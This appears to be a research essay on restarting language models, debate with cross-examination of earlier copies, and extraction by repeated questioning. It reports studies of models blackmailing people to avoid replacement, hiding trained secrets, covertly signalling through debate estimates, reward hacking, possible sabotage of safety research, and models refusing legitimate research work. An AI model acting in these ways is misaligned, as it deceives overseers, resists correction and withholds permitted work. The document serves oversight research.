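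A protocol is resettably sound if a prover that can reset the verifier still can't convince it of a false statement. Barak and colleagues achieve this by having the verifier compute its challenges with a pseudorandom function of the prover's messages, so a new message produces a new challenge. This doesn't protect a protocol with twenty rounds of one-bit challenges, because the prover can retry each round until it guesses right. But in a three-message protocol with 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, each retry has a negligible chance of success.

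A party that can reset the other gains the same ability that a security proof gives to its simulator or extractor. Bitansky, Kellner and Shmueli (2021), in *Post-quantum Resettably-Sound Zero Knowledge*, explain that a prover that can reset the verifier can run any black-box simulator and use its output to cheat. Except for easy problems, a resettably sound protocol can therefore be zero-knowledge only if its simulator uses the verifier's program. Bitansky et al. also prove a quantum version of this result for provers that can reset the verifier in superposition, and use the measure-and-reprogram technique to make some protocols safe against such provers.

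These defences assume an attacker who can reset a device but cannot look inside it. The developer of an AI system can reset the system and also inspect its state. If the system used a secret key to choose its random numbers, a complete copy of its state would include the key.

### What it takes to restart a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. From its weights and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. The state of a model in use has five parts:

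- The weights are the numbers fixed by training, and they normally stay the same during use.
- The context is all the text that the model is working from, including hidden instructions, the user's messages, results from tools and the model's own earlier output and reasoning.
- The cached activations are intermediate results for earlier tokens, stored to save time.
- The sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how strongly the procedure favours likely tokens.
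- The random seed determines the sequence of pseudorandom numbers that the procedure uses.

The weights and the full context are enough to restart the model at any point. The cached activations depend only on these two, so the computer can recalculate them. The sampling settings and the seed affect which token the sampler picks, but not the probabilities the model assigns before sampling.

Saving many points takes little extra storage because they all use the same weights. At four bytes per token, a context of 100,000 tokens takes 400 kilobytes. The weights of a model with 235 billion parameters take 470 gigabytes at two bytes each, but one copy is enough. If a system continues to learn while in use, each saved point also needs its own copy of the weights.

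Reading this state does not change it, and the number of restarts is not limited as it is for a quantum prover. It is less clear whether the same could ever be true of a person. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats whether anyone could copy a brain as an open question. If the way a person thinks depends only on large-scale features such as the connections between neurons, a detailed enough scan might work. If it also depends on quantum details, the no-cloning theorem could prevent an exact copy.

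### Exact replays and fresh samples

Someone who has saved a model's state can rerun it in two ways. An exact replay uses the same seed and settings and should produce the same text, which is useful for checking a record. A fresh sample uses the same weights and context but new random numbers, so it shows what else the model might have written. Questioning a debater as it was at an earlier point requires only the saved weights and context, since the question is new.

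Fixing the seed does not guarantee an exact replay of a model's answer, and Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, notes that people often ask why. Even at temperature 0, where the procedure always picks the most likely token, the same request can produce different text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, measured this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

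Differences between replays begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines found that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor always gave exactly the same result, and that the calculations a language model needs to produce text are repeatable in this sense. This contradicts what many people had assumed, that the order varies because a graphics processor runs many calculations at once and they finish at different times.

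The same prompt can produce different text because a server processes several users' requests together, in batches. The batch size affects how the processor splits up its sums, and therefore how it rounds them. It depends on how busy the server is, which an individual user can neither see nor control. The rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and that choice affects all the later text.

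Caching causes a similar problem. Suppose the processor adds numbers in blocks of 32, with 80 earlier tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. Handling the two groups separately takes five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, while handling all 128 together takes four. A model restarted from its text alone may therefore round differently from one that continues from its cache.

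Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch or the cache, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with the rewritten calculations and 26 seconds with the standard software. The changes make results repeatable only on the same kind of hardware with the same software version.

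Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, studied the effect of numerical precision and proposed a different remedy. Their system stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32 bits, which reduces rounding errors without doubling the memory the weights need.

An extractor that relies on fresh samples does not need this accuracy. Unlike measuring a quantum prover, rounding does not change the saved state, so errors in one run do not carry over to the next.

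### Agents and the outside world

An AI agent may edit files, run programs, keep notes and exchange messages with other agents or outside services. All of this affects what it does next, so its weights and context are not enough to restart it. If the agent works inside a virtual machine, a full snapshot also captures its files and running programs, whereas a volume snapshot copies only what is stored on disk. If the model runs on another computer, its context has to be saved separately. When several agents work together, their states have to be saved at the same moment, or one saved state may include a reply to a message that another agent, in its own saved state, has not yet sent.

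No snapshot includes the outside world. Suppose an agent emails a supplier and offers to pay 100 dollars, and its operator then restores it to a point before the email. The agent has no record of the offer, but the supplier still has it. If the agent now offers 120 dollars, the supplier has two answers from the same state, like a client that connects twice to a web server that was reset in between. The operator could hold back all emails until it is sure it won't restore the agent, but the agent would get no replies in the meantime.

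A replay can use recorded replies instead of requesting new ones. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a program that records everything passing between an agent and the network. During a replay, agrepl cuts off the network, matches each of the agent's requests to the recorded one and returns the recorded response. All 250 replays, across five kinds of task, reproduced the original run, and the typical step took 98.3 percent less time. This is the developer's own evaluation in a preprint, and five kinds of task cover little of what agents do.

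Replaying an agent from recorded responses reproduces what happened but cannot show what would have happened otherwise. If the agent reaches its model over the network, the replay returns the model's recorded output without running the model again. If someone changes the agent's instructions and it makes a new request, the record contains no response to it, so the operator has to invent one or send the request to the real service, which may have changed since the recording. An extractor needs to ask different questions from the same state, so it can rely on recorded responses only until the agent makes a request that is not in the record.

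### Who can restart a model

A developer can restart its own models from any point for which it has kept the weights and the full context. A user who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) can do the same with their own conversations. Someone who uses a model through a company's website or programming interface lacks the weights and often the model's hidden instructions and reasoning.

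| | Weights | Context | Control over sampling and batches | Possible replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Complete, if kept | Full | Exact replays and fresh samples |
| User of an open-weight model | Yes | Complete for their own conversations | Full on their own hardware | Exact replays and fresh samples of their own conversations |
| Outside user | No | Visible part only | Limited to the settings on offer | Fresh samples from the visible conversation |

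An outside user can resend the visible conversation, with or without changes, but this restores the earlier state only if no hidden part of the context is missing. Suppose a model reasons in private that a file is dangerous, then tells the user only that it will not open the file. A new copy that sees only the refusal may give a different reason for it. The company may also have replaced the model in the meantime. Running an open-weight model avoids both problems, although Thinking Machines notes that standard software also gives varying results on a user's own hardware.

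Someone who has the machine running a model can sometimes recover the model's weights. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents AiP, a tool that recovers models from copies of a computer's main memory and graphics memory. It finds the model's description in main memory, uses the size and shape of each layer to locate the weights, and rebuilds the model on another computer. AiP recovered all 30 test models exactly. The largest had about 94 million parameters, and all of them classified images or text, so the result does not show that AiP would work on a large language model. AiP also assumes that the model runs on standard software that nobody has disguised.

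Oygenblik and colleagues developed AiP to investigate systems that keep learning after release, such as a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign. The manufacturer's original copy would differ from the model that made the mistake. In a simulation, they trained image classifiers on data containing a hidden trigger, such as a small patch on a sign, that made the models misread the sign. A method that could only query the deployed model found none of the triggers. A method that used the recovered weights found them in every affected model, with a few false alarms, and took a small fraction of the time.

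## Cross-examining earlier copies of an AI in debate

If a developer restarts a model from the same saved point before every question, the model answers each one without knowing the others, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit what it said earlier. Its answers amount to a fixed table with one entry for every possible question.

A verifier can check much more with a fixed table of answers than with a prover that remembers the conversation. Suppose a prover claims to know a valid three-colouring of a graph that has none. The verifier picks an edge and asks for the colour of one end, then the other. A prover that remembers its first answer names a different colour the second time and always passes. If the verifier resets the prover between the two questions, both answers come from one fixed assignment of colours, which must give the same colour to both ends of at least one edge. In a graph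 with 100 edges, a random edge therefore exposes the prover with probability at least 1/100. After 1,000 random edges, its chance of still passing is below one in 20,000.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input length, however long it takes. It includes many questions about which player can force a win in a board game of limited length. NEXP is a larger counterpart of NP in which solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. An example is deciding whether a graph with 2¹⁰⁰ vertices can be three-coloured, when the input is a short program that computes whether any two given vertices share an edge. Most theorists believe that NEXP contains problems outside PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

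Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, start from the example of two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. They proved that a verifier who questions several provers that cannot communicate can check exactly the same problems as a verifier who consults one prover whose answers are fixed in advance, as if written in a table. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, show how to get such a table from two provers. The verifier asks one prover all its questions, then picks one at random and repeats it to the other. The second prover hears only that question, so its answer cannot depend on the rest. If the verifier asks 100 questions and the first prover departs from the second's table even once, the verifier catches it with probability at least 1/100, and can repeat the whole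 procedure to raise that chance. Resetting a single prover before every question gives the verifier the table directly.

The two classes differ because of how hard it is to find a prover's best strategy. For a prover that remembers, one can go through every possible conversation and choose the best reply at each point. Each choice depends only on the conversation so far, so the calculation can reuse the same memory for each branch, and polynomial memory is enough. A fixed table must give the same answer to a question in every conversation where it comes up, so the branches are not independent. Fortnow and colleagues instead guess the whole exponentially long table and test it against every possible sequence of the verifier's coin tosses, which puts the problem in NEXP.

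Verifiers can reach both limits. Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, showed that a prover that remembers can convince an efficient verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. Babai and colleagues showed that a fixed table is enough for all of NEXP. Their prover encodes its solution as a low-degree polynomial in many variables, because a false colouring of a graph with 2¹⁰⁰ vertices might be wrong at a single edge, which checks of random edges would almost certainly miss. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a small share of points, so an error anywhere in the solution shows up at most of the points the verifier might pick. The verifier must also test that the table is close to such a polynomial, and much of the proof deals with that test.

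### Debate and the problem of ambiguity

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot answer unaided. Two systems defend opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and developers train both systems to win. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy, because an opponent can point out the flaw in a false argument.

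Debate can settle claims about computations too long for the judge to follow. Suppose a debater claims that a computation of about a million steps ends in a certain state. The debater must give the state at the halfway point, and its opponent says which half contains an error. They repeat this on that half, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE this way. But the judge must be able to read the states. If a single state is longer than the debate, the debaters can only describe it vaguely.

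*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a practical version of this problem that a team at OpenAI ran into in late 2019. People played the debaters and argued about tricky physics questions, one honestly and the other for a wrong answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The dishonest debater could often escape by keeping their terms ambiguous.

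One question was about an iceberg that floats in a tub and has a large air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but that does not make the water spill. If it includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but its displacement does not increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. The honest debater did not have enough space to explain this to a judge.

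### Questioning the debater as it was

The team's remedy was to let a debater question a copy of its opponent from the moment when the opponent made the claim. The copy has not seen the later debate, so it does not know which part of the argument will come under attack. The rules worked as follows:

1. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims, then object to each other's claims.
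2. A debater may concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, so the dispute narrows.
3. Instead of making an argument, a debater may pick an earlier statement and write a question of at most 200 characters. A copy of the debater who wrote the statement, as it was at that moment, answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The questioner may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show.
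5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the last narrow dispute, and that settles the whole debate.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a dispute about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When challenged, it claims there are five primes up to 10, and then that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks an earlier copy what "between" means, and the copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 fits, so the claim is false. If the copy had included 5, the range would have contained two primes, but the total of five would have counted 5 twice, because it is also one of the three primes up to 5.

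If a debater's copies answer consistently, the debater has committed itself to one meaning, and its opponent can attack whichever claim is false under that meaning. If they answer inconsistently, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. A contradiction that appears in one answer in five will show up at least once in ten answers with probability 0.89. The same rule can hurt an honest debater. If its copies make a careless mistake one time in twenty, a dishonest opponent who asks ten times will find a mistake to quote about 40 percent of the time.

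Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. They sketch the argument for a computation whose states are too long to read. Suppose that copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate, asked for any single bit of any state, give one particular value more than half the time. These values form a fixed record of the whole computation. If the record ends in a false result, it must contain a wrong step, and the honest debater steers the dispute towards that step, which depends on only a few bits. If the dishonest debater keeps to the record, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If it changes a bit, the honest debater asks ten copies from the start about that bit, and the chance that none of them contradicts it is less than one in a thousand.

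The same idea handles the colouring of 2¹⁰⁰ vertices. One debater claims to have a valid colouring, the other names a badly coloured edge, and the judge compares the colours that two separate copies of the first debater give for its ends. The judge needs no polynomial encoding, because the opponent finds the error. But the opponent may need unlimited computing power to always find it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) repeat the NEXP claim for debaters with unlimited computing power, but say it remains unclear whether debate works when that power is limited.

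### Standing in for copies of people

Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes for questioning an earlier copy. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer to a cross-examination question can send the debate back to the round the question was about. The opponent confirms the answer, and both replay the debate from there. If the debate ends without further backtracking, each side could predict the answers it wanted to use. The method depends on good faith, because a losing debater could backtrack forever.

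The second substitute uses teams of two, with one partner from each team waiting outside the room. If a debater suspects that an opponent has tailored an answer to the later debate, the opponent's partner reads the debate up to the earlier point and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and wins the debate by correctly guessing which one came from the opponent's partner. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version. A reader commented that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always challenge.

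A copy of a language model is much easier to obtain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a form of cross-examination in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate and ask it to commit to whether a statement is true or false. The main debate then resumes with that commitment.

### A theorem for debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a result in which the honest debater needs only modest computing power. The paper models a task as a program M that takes T steps, some of which ask a person for a judgement. It treats the person as a black box, since nobody can write down the rules of human judgement. Many classical results about single or cooperating provers fail when the computation consults a black box, and the paper avoids this problem by making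 the provers compete.

In the paper's definition of cross-examination, both debaters and the verifier may question independent, non-communicating copies of either debater, and the verifier may read selected parts of the debate. The theorem is that debate with cross-examination can decide any problem that M decides in T steps. In the table, l is the length of a question to the human judge, S is the memory that M uses, and the costs leave out constant factors.

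| | Without cross-examination | With cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Work for each honest debater | T log T | T log T |
| Work for the verifier | S log T | l log T |
| Questions to the human judge | A constant number | A constant number |

For a task of a million steps with a memory of 100,000 bits and questions of 1,000 bits, cross-examination cuts the verifier's work from about two million units to 20,000. The protocol has three steps:

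1. Debater A, who claims that M's answer is yes, writes out the full record of the computation.
2. Debater B names one step that it says is wrong and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks that one step, asking the human judge if the step calls for a judgement.

If the answer is yes, A can write the true record, and every step passes. If it is no, any record that ends in yes contains a wrong step, and B finds it by running M. An honest debater therefore always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A has to write the whole record before it learns which step B will name, so the record is a written-out fixed table. Nobody has to question a copy in this protocol, but copies would be necessary if the record were too long to write out, as in the NEXP argument.

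Even without cross-examination, a verifier sometimes needs to read only a little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of an ordinary debate a verifier must inspect. For any function that a circuit with s gates can compute, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 for a million gates.

### When human judgement varies

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the 2023 paper also proves a version of its result with random judgements. Debater A states the probability that a person would say yes at each step. The debaters then draw a random number together, and this number and the stated probability determine the answer the computation uses. Debater B can stop the debate at any step if it thinks A's probability is wrong, and the verifier then asks people.

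Suppose A is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning and excludes one because it has a clear flaw. A estimates that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw, and B disputes the estimate. If close to three quarters of the raters agree, A wins.

The theorem assumes that if the probabilities of individual judgements each shift by at most δ, the chance of a yes at the end shifts by at most Kδ, for some number K. The verifier then reaches the right verdict with probability at least 3/5, which repetition can raise. The number of questions it asks is proportional to K² and doesn't depend on the length of the task, but the constants in the proof are very large. Even for K = 1, the verifier samples about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because it has to detect errors of about 1/600 in A's estimate. The constants can probably be reduced, but the theorem does not yet describe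 a practical procedure.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) found in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that, under this protocol, A can win with an honest result and still use its estimates to pass on other information. For example, it could shade each estimate slightly upwards if some unrelated claim is true and slightly downwards if it is false. The verifier tolerates small errors, so A keeps its chance of winning, and the total information it passes on can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their partial remedy is to check several rounds together for errors that persist in one direction.

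### What the copies may share

The theorems allow the copies to agree on a strategy in advance, and copies of one model can do so without communicating because they have the same weights. Agreement between them therefore proves little, since an AI system can tell the same lie from every starting point. Cross-examination exposes a lie only if every consistent version of it contains an error that the opponent can find and the judge can recognise.

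The copies must not exchange messages during the questioning. If an AI debater can write notes to a file that its copies read, the copies can adjust their answers to each other, and the table is no longer fixed. Babai and colleagues had to rule out signaling through the timing of messages, and they suggest fixing the schedule in advance. The wording of a question can also reveal information, since a copy asked what "displacement" means may guess that its opponent plans to attack that word.

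Copies should share some random choices and make others afresh. In the colouring example, two honest copies that each pick their own valid colouring at random may give neighbouring vertices the same colour and look dishonest, so the prover must choose the colouring before it is copied. When debaters draw a random number together, however, each contribution must be fresh and secret. In the 2023 protocol, each debater asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and keep the fractional part. A copy that knew the other number was 0.7 could answer 0.4 to get a result of 0.1. If an operator restores a copy with its old random seed, the opponent could learn the copy's number beforehand from another copy.

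Barnes and colleagues also worried that training with cross-examination could be unstable. A debater wants to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, but predictable to its own copies, so that they give matching answers. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where both members of a team must choose the same move without a secret way to coordinate. They suspect that this game has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one team would want to change its own.

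### Arguments too large for either debater

Cross-examination does not help against an obfuscated argument, which Buhl and colleagues define as one containing a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. The dishonest debater can answer every question consistently because it does not know where its own argument fails, and an honest opponent with the same abilities does not know what to attack.

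The OpenAI team ran into this problem in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes played both sides. She knew that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where the error was.

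Halving the dispute does not solve the problem if the honest debater has to guess which half to pursue. Suppose an argument has about a million parts, 1,000 of which are wrong. Each random choice discards about half the remaining errors, so after 20 choices the part that is left contains an error only about one time in a thousand, and the dishonest debater almost always wins.

The 2023 theorem avoids this situation because the honest debater can carry out the whole computation, and a person with enough time could check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open how to handle tasks without such a checkable computation. Buhl and colleagues rely on a newer protocol, prover–estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. They believe it makes obfuscated arguments a losing strategy, provided that small errors in the probabilities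 do not change the result much. If this condition fails, the protocol gives no answer. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, present a protocol for problems that people can break down in this stable way. They prove that no other protocol for this class can do better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

### Experiments with and without earlier copies

Barnes and colleagues tested cross-examination with people in place of AI copies. They write that it "seems to help in practice", but they base this on a few examples rather than a comparison of success rates.

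Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested ordinary debate, in which the debaters see the conversation as it develops. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges could question two GPT-4o debaters during three rounds. Unlike an earlier copy, the debater who answered had seen everything said so far and could adapt its answer to it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. Advice from a single AI did not improve their accuracy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although the fall was not statistically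 significant.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a form of debate, an added round of criticism without assigned sides, during training with another AI model as the judge. This reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, compared with the same kind of training without debate.

These results support debate as a source of useful criticism, at least for human judges and in this kind of training, but they do not measure the advantage of a fixed table. Carro and colleagues did have to deal with ambiguity, so they told each debater to keep to one coherent line of argument, to keep the two from drifting towards the same position in different words. A model trained to win might ignore such an instruction, but questioning its earlier copies could show the judge that it had changed its meaning.

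## How far repeated questioning of an AI works as an extractor

Cross-examining earlier copies of a debater can show a judge that its answers contradict each other. An extractor has to do more, because it must output the witness. It needs a saved state to return to, randomly chosen challenges, a way to check each answer, and a rule for computing the witness from several acceptable answers. A developer can save a language model's state and draw questions at random, but whether the answers can be checked and combined into a witness depends on what the developer asks for.

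| The extractor needs | When the model has committed to a solution | When the model answers in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Saved state | Weights, context and files just after the commitment | Weights and context |
| Random challenge | Randomly chosen positions of the solution | A random choice among prepared questions |
| Check on each answer | Hash values and the rules of the problem | Only if someone can verify the answer independently |
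| Combining rule | Put each symbol in its place | None in general |

### A solution the model has committed to

Suppose a model claims to have found a valid timetable for a large school. Acting as the prover in Kilian's protocol, it encodes the timetable as a probabilistically checkable proof of 1,000 bits (a real one would be much longer), builds a Merkle tree over the proof with an ordinary hashing program, and reports the root. The developer saves the model's state, including the files that contain the tree. Like the protocol's extractor, the developer then reruns the model from that state with random challenges and fills in the proof bits that each acceptable answer opens.

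Chiesa and colleagues give k = 6ℓ · ln(2|Σ|) as a sufficient number of acceptable answers. For 1,000 binary symbols (ℓ = 1,000, |Σ| = 2), k is 6,000 · ln 4, or about 8,318. If the model answers half of the challenges acceptably (ε = 0.5), collecting that many takes about 16,636 runs on average. At 500 tokens per run, that is about 8.3 million tokens.

A model that opens every position it is asked for would need far fewer runs. If each answer opens ten random positions, 1,000 acceptable answers usually cover the whole string. The larger number of runs also allows for a model that avoids certain positions. Such a model could, for example, refuse every challenge that touches any of 67 particular positions and still answer half of all challenges, and no number of runs would reveal those 67 bits. Even so, the rebuilt string almost certainly passes the proof's check on at least a quarter of random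 challenges (ε/2). If the encoding is a proof of knowledge with a knowledge error below 1/4, a further algorithm can compute the timetable from that string.

This argument assumes nothing about the model's honesty or motives. It applies to any classical system that answers half of the challenges from the saved state and cannot find collisions in the hash function. The developer may not need the extractor, though, because the timetable may be readable in the saved context. Extraction is useful when the solution is stored in a form that nobody can read, such as the weights, or when an outside auditor is allowed to run the model but not inspect it.

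### Why two plausible answers do not add up to the truth

Suppose the developer asks the model whether it skipped any of the tests it was told to run. The developer can restore the saved state before each question and vary the wording, but has no check for whether a "no" is honest. The success probability ε therefore has no clear meaning here.

Repeated questioning also has no rule for combining answers. In Schnorr's protocol, two acceptable answers give two equations in two unknowns, and solving them gives the witness. If two free-text answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction does not show which. If they agree, the model may be right, but a consistent lie would look the same, as it does in debate, and so would a mistake learned in training.

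More runs give a better estimate of how often the model gives each answer. If a model admits skipping the tests in 3 percent of runs, there is about a 5 percent chance that 100 runs will contain no admission. A hundred denials are therefore good evidence that the model rarely admits skipping the tests, but weak evidence about whether it skipped them.

Repeated questioning is much more useful if the developer can verify a true answer. For example, if the model names the file where it hid the failed tests, the developer can open that file. One correct answer among thousands of denials is then enough.

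### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, measured how well different kinds of questioning work against a model that denies what it knows. They trained three kinds of model. One gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another followed an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, without revealing the instruction. The third gave advice that fitted the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret from the trained model's responses.

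Sampling at a high temperature was largely ineffective when the questions asked for the secret directly. The small improvement came mostly from less coherent text that happened to contain clues, such as gender-specific emojis.

Prefilling worked much better. The questioner writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. With this method, the auditor found the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked about as well. Both methods did worse on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word, but they improved when the questioner asked for it in another language.

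Cywiński and colleagues also gave the auditor information from inside the model, such as the words its middle layers were closest to predicting. This consistently helped, but less than prefilling did. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so only some of the runs left traces of the secret inside the model.

Prefilling differs from rewinding because it puts the model in a state that it never reached by itself. A model with no secret would also have to finish the sentence "My secret is:". Cywiński and colleagues knew which completions were right because they had planted the secrets, but an auditor of an ordinary model can't check completions this way. The researchers also note that each secret came from a single round of training, and that secrets learned through longer, more varied training may be harder to find.

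### Resampling a model's reasoning

A developer can use repeated runs to answer questions about the model's own behaviour without a witness. To learn what the model would have done had it not written a certain sentence, the developer needs to measure the distribution of its answers.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence of a model's reasoning affects its final answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning for each. The 20 texts averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they used only those in which the model replaced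 the sentence with one that had a different meaning. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two distributions of final answers.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had the most influence, while calculations and recalled facts had less. But when Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once, calculations seemed to matter most. A forced answer shows what the model can already conclude at that point, but not that an earlier plan may have made the calculation almost inevitable.

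As an independent check, they blocked the model's later computations from using one sentence and measured how much the following sentences changed. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 texts, but the average correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to test whether a model's stated reason for an action had caused it. In their test scenario, some models blackmail a person to avoid being replaced and mention their own survival in their reasoning. For each of four models, the researchers took 20 texts that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A model often repeats an idea later if one sentence is removed, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared.

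Remarks about survival disappeared after one to four attempts, faster than any other type of sentence. Removing them barely changed what the model did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions was 0.001 to 0.003, and a value of 0.002 corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50 percent. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more influence. Someone who had asked the model for its motive, or read its reasoning once, could easily have accepted survival as the explanation.

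The same paper gives a reason to prefer a model's own saved states to edited ones. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as a remark about its consequences. When they wrote the sentences by hand, 24.5 percent had no effect on the text that followed. When they resampled until the model wrote a sentence with the intended meaning, 11.4 percent had no effect. The resampled sentences also changed the final decision more.

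Resampling can also reveal an influence that the model never mentions. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of that answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each they picked a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first part of this reasoning, and let it continue 100 times. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more of the reasoning. The hint had slightly biased many steps, so no single sentence revealed it. However, Macar and colleagues could isolate the hint's effect only because they knew what the hint was and could remove it.

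### Audits that branch

Developers also use saved conversations to look for bad behaviour they have not yet seen. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, questions another, the target, while playing its users and simulating the results of its tools. The auditor can return the conversation to an earlier point and try something else. A third model, the judge, scores the transcripts. Anthropic first tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. Five models each ran every scenario as auditor and scored every transcript as judge, giving 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores per target.

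Early versions of the auditor rarely returned to an earlier point in the conversation. When the target refused a request, the auditor kept asking in similar ways or applied more pressure, and the target usually kept refusing. Anthropic therefore changed the auditor's instructions to encourage it to go back sooner. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, in which the auditor can go back by default. Prefilling is off by default because many of the most advanced models no longer allow it, so auditors of those models cannot use the method that worked best for Cywiński and colleagues.

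Branching makes the results harder to count. Suppose the target says in three branches that it suspects a test, the auditor goes back each time, and the fourth branch contains no such remark. Souly, Kirk and colleagues report three figures for such cases in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). In this example, the figure is 0 if only the last branch counts, 1 if any branch counts, and 0.75 if the branches are averaged.

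The choice matters a great deal when there are many branches, because the target is then more likely to misbehave in at least one. A figure for "any branch" therefore depends on how long the auditor kept trying. The average does not estimate how often the target would misbehave in ordinary use, because the auditor chooses where to go back and what to try next, so its questions are not random challenges.

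Souly and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but people who reviewed a sample of them found only false alarms. Souly and colleagues therefore found no sabotage, although two of the Claude models often openly refused to do the work. They caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident nobody will catch it, and such a model would have passed the audit.

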